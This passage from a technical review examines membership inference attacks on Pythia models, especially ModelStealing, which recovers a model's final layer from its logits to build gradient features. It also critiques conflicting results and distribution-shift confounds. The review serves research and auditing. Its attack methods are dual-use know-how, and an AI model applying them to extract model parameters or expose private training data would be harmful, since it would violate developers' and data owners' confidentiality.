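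The compression is also much milder than in the earlier experiment on the full gradient, which gave poor results. For the 1-billion-parameter model, that experiment reduced vectors of about 125 million numbers to 512 each, a reduction of more than 200,000-fold. Here each column has about 50,000 numbers, so the reduction is roughly a hundredfold.

The classifiers, again a logistic regression and a neural network, receive the compressed matrix and the three norms of the recovered gradient. In the experiments with full gradients, Wang and colleagues trained the network for ten passes through the labeled texts, in batches of 64. For ModelStealing they again trained on 20,000 labeled texts and tested on 4,000 others.

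Even for the smallest Pythia model, the compressed matrix has 262,144 entries, about 13 times the number of training texts. With so many features, a logistic regression can usually separate the training texts perfectly even if their labels are random, so only the separate test is evidence of whether the attack works. The network has even more capacity to memorize, because with 2.1 million inputs, its first layer of 250 units alone would have over 500 million weights.

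### Where the labeled texts could come from

The classifier needs membership labels for the model under attack. An attacker can't train it on Pythia, where membership is public, and then use it on a closed model, because the two models have different final layers and usually different vocabularies.

Members are again easier to find, since an attacker can guess them from common sources. For non-members, Wang and colleagues suggest using text written after the model's release. But *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) warns that labels based on dates may confound membership with other differences between the texts. This risk is greater for a trained attack than for a fixed formula such as the loss, because training finds whatever difference best separates the groups.

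*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same four researchers as ModelStealing, offers a cleaner source of labels. Developers usually shuffle their data before training, so the texts a model saw before a given point in training come from the same distribution as those it saw afterwards. A researcher can take a copy of the model saved at that point and use the earlier texts as members and the later ones as non-members. This requires the saved copy, the data and the training order, which some open projects publish but only the developer has for a closed model.

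A publisher might have better non-members than most attackers have, such as unpublished drafts from the same years as its published articles. Even these could differ from members, since editors will have changed the published versions.

An attack trained on labels from one kind of text may also work poorly on another. For example, an attacker might have thousands of labeled Wikipedia articles but want to test a novel. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark with nine domains of text, tests trained attacks with labels from the same domain and with labels from only the other eight.

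A court or an auditor could require the developer to provide labels. SAFR AI Lab's *Precise Detection and Extraction of Training Data from LLMs*, a summary by the ModelStealing researchers, suggests that a company could disclose its weights and as few as 1,000 training examples instead of its whole dataset. With model stealing, it might not have to disclose all the weights. The auditor would also need comparable texts that the company had not trained on, and would have to trust that both samples were random. The figure of 1,000 comes from the attack on full gradients, which uses at most 1,170 features. ModelStealing uses hundreds of thousands or millions, and Wang and colleagues report results for it only with 20,000 labeled texts.

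### What the stolen layer adds

Every feature in ModelStealing, including the recovered layer, is a function of the logits. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker could skip the singular value decomposition and use the logit vectors from *h* prompts as the layer, with some loss of precision. Finlayson and colleagues describe the same idea geometrically. Any *h* linearly independent outputs form a basis for all the outputs the model can produce, so every new logit vector is a weighted sum of those *h* vectors. These weights are the "hidden state" in the attacker's coordinates. In the four-token model used earlier to explain the recovery, the third logit vector was twice the first minus the second, so with the first two vectors as the layer, its hidden state would be (2, −1).

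By the *data processing inequality* from information theory, processing data cannot add information about anything else. The best possible test using the recovered gradients therefore cannot beat the best possible test using the logits they came from. It may well do worse, because summing over positions hides what each token contributed and the random projection loses more detail. The loss itself is not among the features that Wang and colleagues list.

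An attacker could even compute a version of the gradient without stealing anything, by using the logits in place of the hidden state in step 4:

$$\sum_t r_t\, z_t^{\top} = \nabla_W \ell \cdot W^{\top}$$

This matrix does not depend on *A*. For Pythia it would have about 2.5 billion entries per text, but the attacker could use random maps to reduce the number of rows and columns. Wang and colleagues do not report such a comparison, so we cannot tell from their experiments how much recovering the layer contributes.

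The gradient uses much more of the logits than the older tests do. The two texts compared above have the same loss, and Min-K%++ would also give them the same score, because their probabilities are the same three numbers in a different order. Their gradients differ because the gradient also depends on the hidden state and on which tokens the model gave high probability. Experiments would have to show whether these details carry evidence of membership, but an attack that uses only the loss could not detect that evidence.

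A better representation can help a classifier even when it adds no information. The raw logits for a text of 2,048 tokens contain about 100 million numbers, and 20,000 labeled texts are a small training set for learning which of those numbers matter. The compressed gradient is the same size for any length of text, and its form reflects how training changes the layer.

Experiments on a different problem give some idea of how much representation alone can do. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, trained models to reconstruct a hidden prompt from a target model's logprobs. Because about *h* logprobs determine the whole vector, they could compress each one without losing information. They compared their method with an earlier one that used the full vector from a single generation step:

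| Input to the reconstruction model | Exact recovery, Llama 2 Chat | Exact recovery, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full logprobs, one step | 17.0% | 26.6% |
| Compressed logprobs, one step | 24.3% | 27.0% |
| Compressed logprobs, 16 steps | 40.5% | 44.7% |

The first two rows use equivalent information. Compression helped on the chat model and made almost no difference on the base model. On prompts from two other datasets, it raised exact recovery in one of four comparisons and lowered it in three, all by less than about 2.5 percentage points. Nazir and colleagues suggest that any gain comes from making the same information easier for the reconstruction model to use. Adding outputs from more steps provides new information and helped much more.

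ModelStealing also has the advantage of training on 20,000 labeled texts, whereas the loss test and Min-K% train on none. If ModelStealing outperforms them, the reason could be the gradient, the labels or both. A fairer comparison would train a classifier on the same labeled texts using simpler features of the logits, such as the loss at each position.

For the same reason, the attack cannot help settle whether a model's weights reveal more about membership than its outputs, a question on which Sablayrolles et al. and Suri et al. disagree. A service that returns full logits already gives its users everything they need to compute the final layer's gradient, up to a change of coordinates, without being given the weights.

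### Models with shared embeddings

Some models, including GPT-2, use one matrix both as the final layer and to turn input tokens into vectors. Changing an entry then affects the loss in two ways, and the gradient has two terms:

$$\nabla_W \ell = \sum_t r_t\, g_t^{\top} + \sum_t c_t\, b_t^{\top}$$

ModelStealing recovers the first term. In the second, $b_t$ is the gradient with respect to the input vector at position *t*, and $c_t$ is a vector with a 1 for the token at that position and zeros elsewhere. The second term changes only the rows of tokens that occur in the text.

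Computing $b_t$ means passing the prediction error back through every layer of the model. The attacker can pass it through the final layer, since multiplying $r_t$ by the transpose of the recovered layer gives the gradient with respect to the hidden state, again in altered coordinates. Going back further requires the weights of the last transformer layer, which the attacker can't recover from the logits.

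The missing term could matter because it consists of input-embedding gradients, the only gradients on which GradNorm had worked. The Pythia models have separate input and output matrices, so the problem does not affect the published ModelStealing results.

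## Results on the Pythia models with logits and with full gradients

On July 15, 2024, Wang and colleagues withdrew the paper that introduced ModelStealing because of a "software bug in experiments". They did not say what the bug was or which results it affected. Every ModelStealing score below comes from the last version before the withdrawal, as do the paper's scores for GradNorm, FLoRa and the gradient classifiers.

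These appear to be the only published scores for ModelStealing. CheckMIABench, a 2026 benchmark by the same four researchers, tested six older attacks but neither ModelStealing nor the gradient classifiers. In July 2026, their project website still presented the original results without a withdrawal notice. The code is public, and the gradient experiments took about three days on one graphics processor, so other researchers could repeat them with little computing power.

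### The test

Wang and colleagues used seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the deduplicated Pile. They took copies saved after 98,000 of the 143,000 training steps, just before the end of the first pass through the data, so each model had trained once on nearly every text.

For each model, the researchers tested the attacks on 2,000 random texts from the training data and 2,000 from the Pile's validation split. They treated the two groups as comparable, although only the training data had been deduplicated. The confidence intervals come from resampling the test texts, so they account for chance in the choice of texts but not for variation from retraining the classifier or recovering the final layer from different prompts. The researchers read the logits directly from the open models and did not attack any commercial service.

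### Scores on the 1-billion-parameter model

The paper compares seven attacks on this model:

| Attack | Access needed | AUC | TPR at 0.5% FPR | Members caught, of 2,000 | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Logits | 0.534 | 0.25% | 5 | 4.2% |
| Min-K% | Logits | 0.539 | 0.25% | 5 | 3.7% |
| MoPe | Weights | 0.557 | 0.05% | 1 | 4.1% |
| GradNorm | Weights | 0.667 | 0.0% | 0 | 5.0% |
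| ModelStealing | Logits | 0.694 | 1.15% | 23 | 8.4% or 11.1% |
| Gradient classifier, logistic regression | Weights | 0.786 | 5.45% | 109 | 33.5% |
| Gradient classifier, neural network | Weights | 0.777 | 22.0% | 440 | 32.5% |

(The paper gives two values for ModelStealing's TPR at an FPR of 5%.)

ModelStealing has a higher AUC than the two other logit attacks and than MoPe and GradNorm, which need the weights. But it identifies few members with confidence. At an FPR of 0.5%, it correctly identifies 23 members and wrongly flags 10 non-members, while guessing would identify about 10 members. The confidence interval for its TPR runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so the lower end is no better than guessing.

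The two gradient classifiers have almost the same AUC, but at an FPR of 0.5% the network identifies four times as many members as the logistic regression. Raising the FPR to 5% increases the network's TPR only from 22.0% to 32.5%. The network therefore separates about a fifth of the members from almost all the non-members, but distinguishes the rest much less clearly.

According to the paper's abstract, the new attacks perform "hundreds of times better" than the baselines. At an FPR of 0.5%, the network identified 88 times as many members as the loss test. The ratio reaches the hundreds only against MoPe, which identified one member, or GradNorm, which identified none.

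The gap between ModelStealing and the gradient classifiers reflects the choice of features as well as access to the weights, and the features can matter more. ModelStealing relies mainly on a random compression of one layer's gradient, while the gradient classifiers use norms from all the layers. A network using only the three norms of the input-embedding gradient had an AUC of 0.722 and a TPR of 4.2% at an FPR of 0.5%, both higher than ModelStealing's. Random compression of the full gradient uses the weights but did worse than ModelStealing.

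The paper's ablations do not include a classifier trained on the true gradient of the final layer, compressed in the same way, which would help separate these effects. If it matched ModelStealing, the unknown matrix *A* would have little effect on performance, and the gap would come from the missing layers or the choice of features.

### How often a flagged text is a member

The *precision* of an attack is the share of flagged texts that are really members. It follows from the odds that a text was a member before the test:

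$$\text{odds after a flag} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

For ModelStealing on the 1-billion-parameter model, the ratio is 1.15/0.5, or 2.3. If half the candidates are members, a flag raises the odds of membership from 1:1 to 2.3:1, a probability of 70%. If one candidate in a hundred is a member, a flag raises the odds from 1:99 to 2.3:99, a probability of about 2%.

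| Attack at 0.5% FPR | TPR/FPR | Precision, half are members | Precision, 1 in 10 | Precision, 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.5 | 33% | 5% | 0.5% |
| ModelStealing | 2.3 | 70% | 20% | 2% |
| Gradient classifier, logistic regression | 10.9 | 92% | 55% | 10% |
| Gradient classifier, neural network | 44 | 98% | 83% | 31% |

A text flagged by the loss test is less likely to be a member than one picked at random. In the earlier example of a publisher with 1,000 members among 100,000 documents, ModelStealing would correctly flag only about 12 members and the gradient network about 220, each with 495 false flags.

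For 95% of ModelStealing's flags to be correct, about 89% of the candidates would have to be members, compared with 30% for the gradient network. Loosening the threshold would not help ModelStealing, because its ratio of TPR to FPR stays at about 2 at FPRs of 1% and 5%.

A test that is weak on single documents can still provide evidence about a large collection. Suppose a publisher tests 10,000 articles that were either all in the training data or all left out. ModelStealing would flag about 115 articles if they were in the training data and 50 if they were not, a difference far too large to be chance if the articles are reasonably independent. But the publisher would need to know that the FPR on its own kind of article is 0.5%, because at an FPR of 1.15% the test would also flag about 115 articles that the model had never seen.

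### Scores across model sizes

The table shows both gradient classifiers and the logistic-regression version of ModelStealing, which had a higher AUC than the neural-network version on every model. The TPRs are at an FPR of 0.5%.

| Parameters | ModelStealing, AUC | Gradient regression, AUC | Gradient network, AUC | ModelStealing, TPR | Gradient regression, TPR | Gradient network, TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
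| 70M | 0.674 | 0.682 | 0.660 | 1.15% | 1.00% | 7.05% |
| 160M | 0.684 | 0.679 | 0.632 | 0.95% | 1.75% | 4.70% |
| 410M | 0.675 | 0.681 | 0.624 | 1.05% | 1.45% | 4.55% |
| 1B | 0.694 | 0.786 | 0.777 | 1.15% | 5.45% | 22.0% |
| 1.4B | 0.685 | 0.787 | 0.738 | 1.50% | 1.60% | 16.1% |
| 2.8B | 0.664 | 0.562 | 0.537 | 2.20% | 1.00% | 0.75% |
| 6.9B | 0.690 | 0.783 | 0.738 | 1.55% | 6.25% | 14.4% |

On the three smallest models, ModelStealing's AUC is within 0.01 of the gradient regression's and slightly above the gradient network's. The gradient network still identifies four to six times as many members as ModelStealing on these models at the strict threshold. On the models with 1 billion, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, ModelStealing's AUC is 0.09 to 0.10 below the gradient regression's. The gap is wider because the gradient classifiers do better on these larger models, while ModelStealing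 scores about the same at every size.

The gradient regression's TPRs are too imprecise for a close ranking. On the largest model, its TPR is 6.25%, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 6.54 percentage points. The network's TPR on the same model is 14.4%, with a margin of 2.6 points.

ModelStealing's neural-network version had AUCs from 0.610 to 0.672, but identified no members at an FPR of 0.5% on any model. On the models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, it identified none even at an FPR of 5%, where random guessing would identify about 100 of the 2,000 members.

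Ties probably explain these zeros. If a network gives the same top score to a large group of texts, the attacker has to flag all of them or none. When the group includes more than 5% of the non-members, flagging it would exceed the permitted FPR, so the measured TPR is zero. A network with far more inputs than training texts could plausibly be this overconfident. Whatever the cause, the attacker cannot use a network with zero TPR at this FPR to pick out a few likely members.

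### The anomaly at 2.8 billion parameters

The gradient classifiers almost fail on the 2.8-billion-parameter model but work well on the next smaller and next larger models, so size alone is unlikely to explain the failure. They also do poorly on this model with every kind of full-gradient feature that Wang and colleagues tried. With only the norms of the layers' gradients, the regression's AUC was 0.549 and the network's was 0.513. With only the input-embedding norms, the AUCs were 0.449 and 0.498, respectively.

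The regression's score of 0.449 is the strangest of these because its confidence interval, 0.431 to 0.467, lies entirely below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The pattern that the regression learned from 20,000 labeled texts was slightly reversed in the test texts. This could have happened because a few texts with extreme gradients misled the regression during training, or because the researchers processed the two sets of texts differently.

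ModelStealing shows no such collapse, with an AUC on this model only slightly lower than on the others and a TPR of 2.20%, the highest of any size. A fault in passing the prediction error back through the model could explain the scores, since it would affect the gradient classifiers but not ModelStealing, which skips that step. Something unusual about this model's gradients could also explain them, and it is impossible to tell from the withdrawal notice whether the bug was involved.

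Anyone with the weights can compute the logits and run ModelStealing, so the best attack with weights is at least as good as the best attack with logits alone. The anomaly therefore shows, at most, that gradient norms were poor features for this model.

### Telling training text from generated text

Another experiment shows how much the gradient classifiers depend on the comparison they learned. Wang and colleagues took the first 50 tokens of 2,000 training texts and had the 1.4-billion-parameter model generate 20 alternative continuations of 50 tokens for each. They then checked how often a classifier ranked the real text above all 20 generated versions, which random guessing would achieve 4.8% of the time.

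The classifiers trained to separate members from held-out texts succeeded only 15.2% of the time with logistic regression and 22.1% with the network. The researchers then trained new classifiers on gradient norms from real training texts and generated texts, and these succeeded 90.1% and 88.3% of the time.

So the original classifiers had not learned a general way to recognize training text. The new ones may not be better at detecting membership, because they could succeed by recognizing machine-written text. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to test the new classifiers on human-written texts that the model had never trained on.

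### Conflicting figures

The paper gives two different sets of TPRs for ModelStealing on the 1-billion-parameter model. The table that compares attacks on this model lists 1.15%, 1.90% and 8.40% at FPRs of 0.5%, 1% and 5%, while the appendix that covers all sizes lists 1.15%, 2.10% and 11.1%. The appendix gives the first set, with identical margins of error, for the 70-million-parameter model, so someone probably copied the wrong row. The TPR at an FPR of 0.5% is the same for both models, so the error does not change the precision figures at that threshold.

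A larger conflict concerns the attack's overall performance. The main text has its own table of logistic-regression results, with the same caption as the one in the appendix but different numbers:

| Parameters | AUC, main text | AUC, appendix | TPR at 0.5% FPR, main text | TPR at 0.5% FPR, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.592 | 0.674 | 0.60% | 1.15% |
| 160M | 0.657 | 0.684 | 1.15% | 0.95% |
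| 410M | 0.643 | 0.675 | 0.95% | 1.05% |
| 1B | 0.666 | 0.694 | 2.25% | 1.15% |
| 1.4B | 0.661 | 0.685 | 1.80% | 1.50% |
| 2.8B | 0.623 | 0.664 | 3.00% | 2.20% |

The main text also gives the highest AUC as 0.65, which matches neither table. The amount of labeled data might explain this. A sentence beside the main-text table mentions 4,000 texts with "a train/test split of 50-50", which could mean that the classifier learned from 2,000 texts instead of 20,000. But the paper also uses "train" and "test" for members and non-members, so the sentence may describe only the test set. Both captions label the members "fine-tune" texts, presumably a leftover from the paper's experiments on fine-tuned models.

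If the main text's TPR of 2.25% for the 1-billion-parameter model is correct, the precision would be 82% when half the candidates are members and 4% when one in a hundred is. That is higher than the appendix figure implies, but still far below the gradient network's.

The researchers' descriptions of the attack also conflict. SAFR AI Lab wrote in its blog post that at low FPRs ModelStealing "performs comparably to our supervised classifiers", and in a figure caption in the paper it is described as "competitive". In the paper's text, however, it is described as worse than the gradient classifiers, "especially in the low FPR range". The scores mostly support the text. ModelStealing roughly matches the gradient regression at the strict threshold on some models, such as the smallest, but it comes close to the gradient network only at 2.8 billion parameters, where the network itself fails. Wang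 and colleagues advise practitioners that pretrained models are currently "only vulnerable to white-box MIAs", meaning membership inference attacks by someone who has the weights.

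## Whether the measured scores reflect membership

The ModelStealing scores measure membership only if the members and non-members are otherwise alike. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the two sets that is unrelated to training.

Wang and colleagues give an extreme example in CheckMIABench, their 2026 benchmark. If every member began with "The quick, brown fox jumps" and no non-member did, an attack could look for those words and be right almost every time without using the model.

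### How a classifier learns the wrong difference

ModelStealing is more exposed to such shifts than a fixed formula like the loss, because it is a trained classifier and its features contain plenty of information about the text itself. The final layer's gradient has a row for each token in the vocabulary, and a word that the model did not expect clearly changes its own row. If the non-members mention the year 2023 more often than the members do, the rows for its tokens will tend to differ between the groups. The random compression mixes the rows but preserves some of this difference, which would appear even if the model had trained on neither group.

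The usual control is a second classifier that uses only the texts. The simplest kind uses a *bag of words*, which records how often each word occurs but not the order. Researchers train it on some of the labeled texts and test it on the rest. If members and non-members come from the same distribution, the classifier's AUC should be about 0.5. A clearly higher AUC means the two groups of texts differ. An AUC of 0.5 is weaker evidence that they don't, because the classifier may have missed a subtler difference.

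### Text-only classifiers on popular test sets

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) ran this control in *SoK* on datasets whose members date from before a cutoff and whose non-members date from after it. They trained a random forest, which combines many small decision trees, on counts of common words. The table compares its AUC with that of the attack published alongside each dataset, where *SoK* reports that figure.

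| Dataset | Text-only AUC | AUC of the attack | Some of the most useful words |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA, 32 tokens | 0.988 | 0.74 | 2014, 2022, 2023 |
| BookMIA (copyrighted books) | 0.937 | 0.88 | didn, wasn, upon |
| Project Gutenberg books | 0.997 | 0.86 | gutenberg, ebook, online |
| arXiv papers | 0.690 | 0.68 | 2007, 2010, prove |
| StackMIA (Stack Exchange posts) | 0.612 | – | magnetic, people, surface |
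| ArXivMIA (abstracts) | 0.596 | – | training, github |

In every comparison, the classifier without access to the model did at least as well as the attack that used it. Removing a shift by hand is hard, as the Gutenberg books show. The books in both groups had been chosen to have matching original publication dates, from 1850 to 1910, but Project Gutenberg had changed the standard text at the beginning and end of its files. After Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last tenth of each book, the AUC was still 0.889, partly because the books that went online later contained fewer racist terms and old-fashioned spellings.

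Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr found the same problem in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2025). According to Wang and colleagues, a bag-of-words classifier identified 94.7% of WikiMIA's members at a false positive rate of 5%, far more than the best attack on that dataset.

These comparisons leave open whether the attacks exploit the shift, since Min-K% is a fixed formula that isn't trained to tell the groups' dates apart. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, tested this by keeping WikiMIA's non-members, which are Wikipedia texts from 2023 onwards, and replacing its members with Wikipedia texts from the Pile's validation split. The Pythia models had trained on neither group, so there was no membership to detect. Min-K% still had an AUC of about 0.7, roughly the same as on the original WikiMIA. Maini and colleagues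 conclude that Min-K% detects whether a model has learned about a subject, which the model can do from other texts. Duan and colleagues had also attributed earlier successes to differences in date.

### The Pile's random split

A random split made before training should avoid this problem. Meeus and colleagues ran their text-only classifier on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members from seven of the Pile's sources, and then on the two versions of MIMIR, which remove non-members that share too much wording with the training data. These are the AUCs:

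| Source | Original split | MIMIR, 13-gram | MIMIR, 7-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.497 | 0.516 | 0.580 |
| Web pages | 0.551 | 0.525 | 0.539 |
| PubMed | 0.481 | 0.508 | 0.783 |
| arXiv | 0.502 | 0.501 | 0.730 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.503 | 0.499 | 0.799 |
| Hacker News | 0.488 | 0.497 | – |
| GitHub | 0.507 | 0.679 | 0.860 |

The original split looks sound on this test. Filtering the non-members distorts the split, because the texts that pass a strict filter are unusual. The distortion is severe in the 7-gram version, which helps explain why the plain loss test scored so well on it. On GitHub, where the overlap is greatest, even the milder filter introduces a shift.

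Meeus and colleagues tried four older attacks and five newer ones on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, using the 13-gram version without GitHub, and none did significantly better than guessing.

Maini and colleagues got less stable results on the original split. Min-K% had an AUC close to 0.5 on Wikipedia, but its AUC varied between 0.4 and 0.7 across different random subsets of the Pile. On arXiv papers and one collection of web pages it was near 0.4, so the attack tended to rank held-out texts as likelier members than the training texts. With 1,000 texts in each group, chance would rarely move an AUC more than 0.03 away from 0.5, so either the subsets were much smaller or the groups differed in ways that a bag of words doesn't capture. Either way, a single AUC of 0.6 or 0.7 from one sample is weak evidence that an attack works.

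No attack was reliable across all the sources. One that replaces words with synonyms did well on philosophy papers, but its AUC was below 0.5 on PubMed abstracts.

### A test set from before and after a checkpoint

Deduplication causes a further problem for the Pythia models trained on the deduplicated Pile, because the validation split was not deduplicated in the same way. Wang and colleagues give the example of two near-identical documents, one of which is removed if both are in the training split, while both remain if they are in the validation split. Repeated material is therefore more common among the non-members. Checking the validation texts against the training texts does not fix this, because it would not remove a pair that occurs only in the validation split.

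CheckMIABench uses no validation split. Its members are training texts from before a saved checkpoint, and its non-members are training texts from after it. Both groups have gone through the same deduplication, division into fixed-length sequences and shuffle.

For Pythia, the researchers used the copy saved at step 97,000. They drew members at random from all earlier steps and non-members from steps 97,000 to 98,500. They stopped there because the first pass through the data ends at about that point, and the model would already have seen any later text. For OLMo 7B, an open model trained on the Dolma dataset, they used the copy from step 400,000, with non-members from steps 401,000 to 452,000.

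They first checked the split with text-only classifiers. The inputs were word counts, word counts weighted towards rarer words, and two kinds of vectors that represent meaning (Word2Vec and BERT). For each input, they trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network, and reported whichever did best on the test texts. Reporting the best result makes finding a shift more likely, but the AUCs were only 0.490 to 0.505 on the Pile and 0.491 to 0.496 on Dolma.

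They then ran six published attacks on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. Each cell gives the AUC, then the TPR at 1% FPR.

| Attack | Pythia 70M | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.513, 0.6% | 0.513, 0.7% | 0.512, 0.7% | 0.513, 0.7% | 0.506, 0.7% | 0.505, 1.0% |
| Min-K% | 0.500, 1.2% | 0.500, 1.1% | 0.498, 0.6% | 0.502, 0.7% | 0.489, 0.6% | 0.504, 1.3% |
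| Min-K%++ | 0.496, 1.1% | 0.499, 1.4% | 0.496, 1.4% | 0.498, 1.3% | 0.489, 1.4% | 0.490, 0.9% |
| zlib | 0.499, 1.6% | 0.499, 1.6% | 0.499, 1.6% | 0.500, 1.6% | 0.499, 1.6% | 0.499, 1.9% |
| MoPe | 0.487, 2.5% | 0.495, 1.5% | 0.504, 1.4% | 0.495, 1.5% | 0.493, 0.6% | – |
| ReCaLL | 0.490, 1.0% | 0.490, 0.6% | 0.493, 0.8% | 0.487, 0.8% | 0.498, 1.0% | 0.521, 1.1% |

The standard error is about 0.013, so random guessing would usually give an AUC between 0.475 and 0.525. All 35 results are in that range. ReCaLL had an AUC of 0.861 on WikiMIA with a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, but it never reached 0.5 on the Pythia models here.

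Only MoPe's TPR on the smallest model stands out. MoPe identified 25 of the 1,000 members there, where guessing would identify about 10, but it identified only 6 on the largest Pythia model it was run on. The results for different model sizes are probably not independent, because the zlib test's identical TPRs suggest that the researchers reused the same texts.

The six attacks did not include ModelStealing, GradNorm or the gradient classifiers, so the benchmark provides no direct evidence about whether those work.

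It also cannot rule out a small effect, such as a true AUC of 0.52, for the six attacks it does cover, because each group has only 1,000 texts. The scores are averages over the whole dataset, and the researchers note that attacks might still work on parts of it, such as GitHub code.

The benchmark also tests single sequences rather than whole documents. Suppose a book fills 50 sequences of training data. Shuffling scatters them across the first pass, and step 97,000 comes about 98% of the way through it. If one of the book's sequences is a non-member, the model has probably trained on about 48 of the other 49. An attack that correctly recognized the book would then wrongly label this sequence a member. The benchmark is therefore too strict a test for a publisher who wants to know whether a model trained on a whole book.

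### What the 2024 scores can show

Wang and colleagues report no text-only control for ModelStealing or the gradient classifiers. SAFR AI Lab assumes in its blog post on the attacks that the training and test texts come from the same distribution. The text-only results of Meeus and colleagues on the original Pile do not settle whether the scores reflect membership, because the 2024 tests used models trained on the deduplicated version.

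Deduplication alone could have helped only to a limited extent. It removed about 38% of the Pile's text, and the validation split is a random sample of the original Pile. About 62% of that split should therefore look just like the members, and the other 38% corresponds to the removed copies.

In the best case for a classifier, it would recognize all of that 38% as non-members and have to guess about the rest. Its AUC would be

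$$0.38 \times 1 + 0.62 \times 0.5 = 0.69$$

The TPR has a similar limit. A rule that flags some share of the members must also flag the same share of the 62% of non-members that look like them, so the TPR can be at most 1/0.62, or about 1.6, times the FPR. At an FPR of 0.5%, the TPR can be at most about 0.8%.

ModelStealing's AUCs range from 0.664 to 0.694, almost exactly at this limit or below it, so in principle the attack could have achieved them without detecting membership. A real classifier would probably score well below the limit, because every removed copy has a close match that stayed in the training data. On the 1-billion-parameter model, ModelStealing's TPR of 1.15% is above the limit of 0.8%, but its confidence interval includes the limit. On the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the TPR is 2.20% and the entire interval is above the limit.

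The gradient network's TPR of 22% is far too high for deduplication to explain. It must come from membership, from some other difference between the groups, or from the software bug that led to the paper's withdrawal.

Wang and colleagues may have prepared the member and non-member texts differently. During training, Pythia reads sequences of exactly 2,048 tokens, which developers make by joining documents end to end and cutting the result, a process called *packing*. The paper gives this length for the members used to train the classifiers, but it gives no length for the non-members and does not mention packing them. An example command on the project website includes a packing option but does not specify which texts it applies to.

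If the non-members were single documents, many would have been shorter than the members. The gradient of an average loss tends to be smaller for a longer text, because the contributions of individual tokens partly cancel, so the shorter non-members would probably have larger gradient norms. The average loss depends much less on length, so the loss attack's weak score in the same test would not rule out a difference in length.

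Three attacks appear in both papers, so comparing their scores gives a rough idea of the effect of changing the test set. On the 1-billion-parameter model, the loss attack's AUC fell from 0.534 in 2024 to 0.513 in 2026, Min-K%'s from 0.539 to 0.502, and MoPe's from 0.557 to 0.495. The first drop is within the margin of error, but the other two are larger than chance would usually produce. The comparison is inexact because the two tests used copies of the model saved 1,000 steps apart and different settings for Min-K%. Still, the older test set seems to have given at least some attacks a small advantage, and a classifier trained on 20,000 of its texts could have exploited the source of that advantage more fully.

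ModelStealing's nearly constant AUC across model sizes also fits this explanation, because a difference between the texts is the same whichever model is attacked. Duan and colleagues, by contrast, found that attacks tend to work slightly better on larger models. This evidence is only suggestive, since the features could also just not capture a signal that grows with model size.

A direct test would be easy to run with data from CheckMIABench. The 1,500 steps that supply its non-members contain about 1.5 million sequences, far more than the 12,000 that ModelStealing needs for training and testing. Researchers could also compute the same gradient features on the 2024 texts with a model that had trained on neither group. If the classifier still had an AUC near 0.69, the signal would be coming from the texts themselves.

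Until someone runs such a test, we can conclude from the 2024 results only that gradients computed from logits can help separate Pile training texts from Pile validation texts, assuming the bug did not affect those results. The separation may not come from membership.

### Proving that a model trained on a particular text

A clean test set would show an attack's average error rate. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that this rate is not enough for a publisher to prove in court that a model trained on one particular text.

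The publisher has to show that the attack would be unlikely to flag the text if the developer had left it out. The relevant false positive rate is

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \mathrm{Train}(D_0)}\left[\,T(f, x) \in S\,\right]$$

Here *D*₀ is the training data without the text *x*, *f* is a model trained on *D*₀, *T* is the attack's score, and *S* is the set of scores that count as evidence of membership. Because the text stays fixed while the model varies, estimating this rate directly would require retraining the model many times without the text, which an outsider cannot do with a large commercial model.

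Researchers instead keep the model fixed and run the attack on other texts known to be non-members. Zhang and colleagues show how much the two rates can differ. Suppose that models trained without *x* have a loss of 0 on it half the time and 1 the other half, while their loss on every other unseen text is always 1. An attack that flags losses below 0.5 would wrongly flag *x* in half of these models, but a test on the other texts would find no false positives.

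The example is artificial, but the same problem could arise in practice because publishers choose which texts to test, and a widely quoted article may have a low loss even if the developer excluded it from the training data. Using non-members written after the model's training also reintroduces the distribution shift, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that a test corrected for this shift would be powerful or widely applicable.

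Stricter test sets help measure the average error rate. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A Missing Testbed for LLM Pre-Training Membership Inference Attacks*, remove duplicates within and between the two groups and apply statistical tests for shifts that simpler checks miss. They provide datasets for Pythia, OLMo and a GPT-2 model they trained. For models without a public random split, Meeus and colleagues suggest borrowing from *regression discontinuity design*, a method that compares cases just on either side of a cutoff. Here, the comparison would be between texts from shortly before and after the end of data collection, which should differ less than texts written years apart. Neither approach provides the error rate for one chosen text.

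### Testing a whole collection

Maini and colleagues propose testing many texts together, which they call *dataset inference*. An author supplies texts that the developer may have used and comparable texts that were never public, such as rejected drafts. A trusted third party, who needs only the model's losses, then does the following:

1. Compute scores from 52 membership attacks, many of them close variants of each other, for every text.
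2. Use half of the texts to fit a linear model that learns which scores separate the two groups.
3. Apply that model to the other half and test whether the groups' average scores differ.

Weak evidence adds up in such a test. If an attack has an AUC of 0.52 and its scores follow a normal distribution, about 2,200 texts in each group would typically be enough for a p-value of 0.01. (The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the groups were really the same.)

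On the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the method distinguished training from validation texts in all 20 Pile sources that Maini and colleagues tested, using 1,000 texts and a p-value threshold of 0.1. This threshold is stricter than it looks because they combined the results of ten random splits with a formula that gives a value below 0.1 only if the individual p-values average about 0.01 or less.

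Comparing two halves of the validation data produced no false positives. But this control cannot detect a shift between training and validation texts, because both halves came from the validation split. Because the method adds up weak evidence across texts, even a slight difference in style between the splits could produce a tiny p-value if the collection were large enough.

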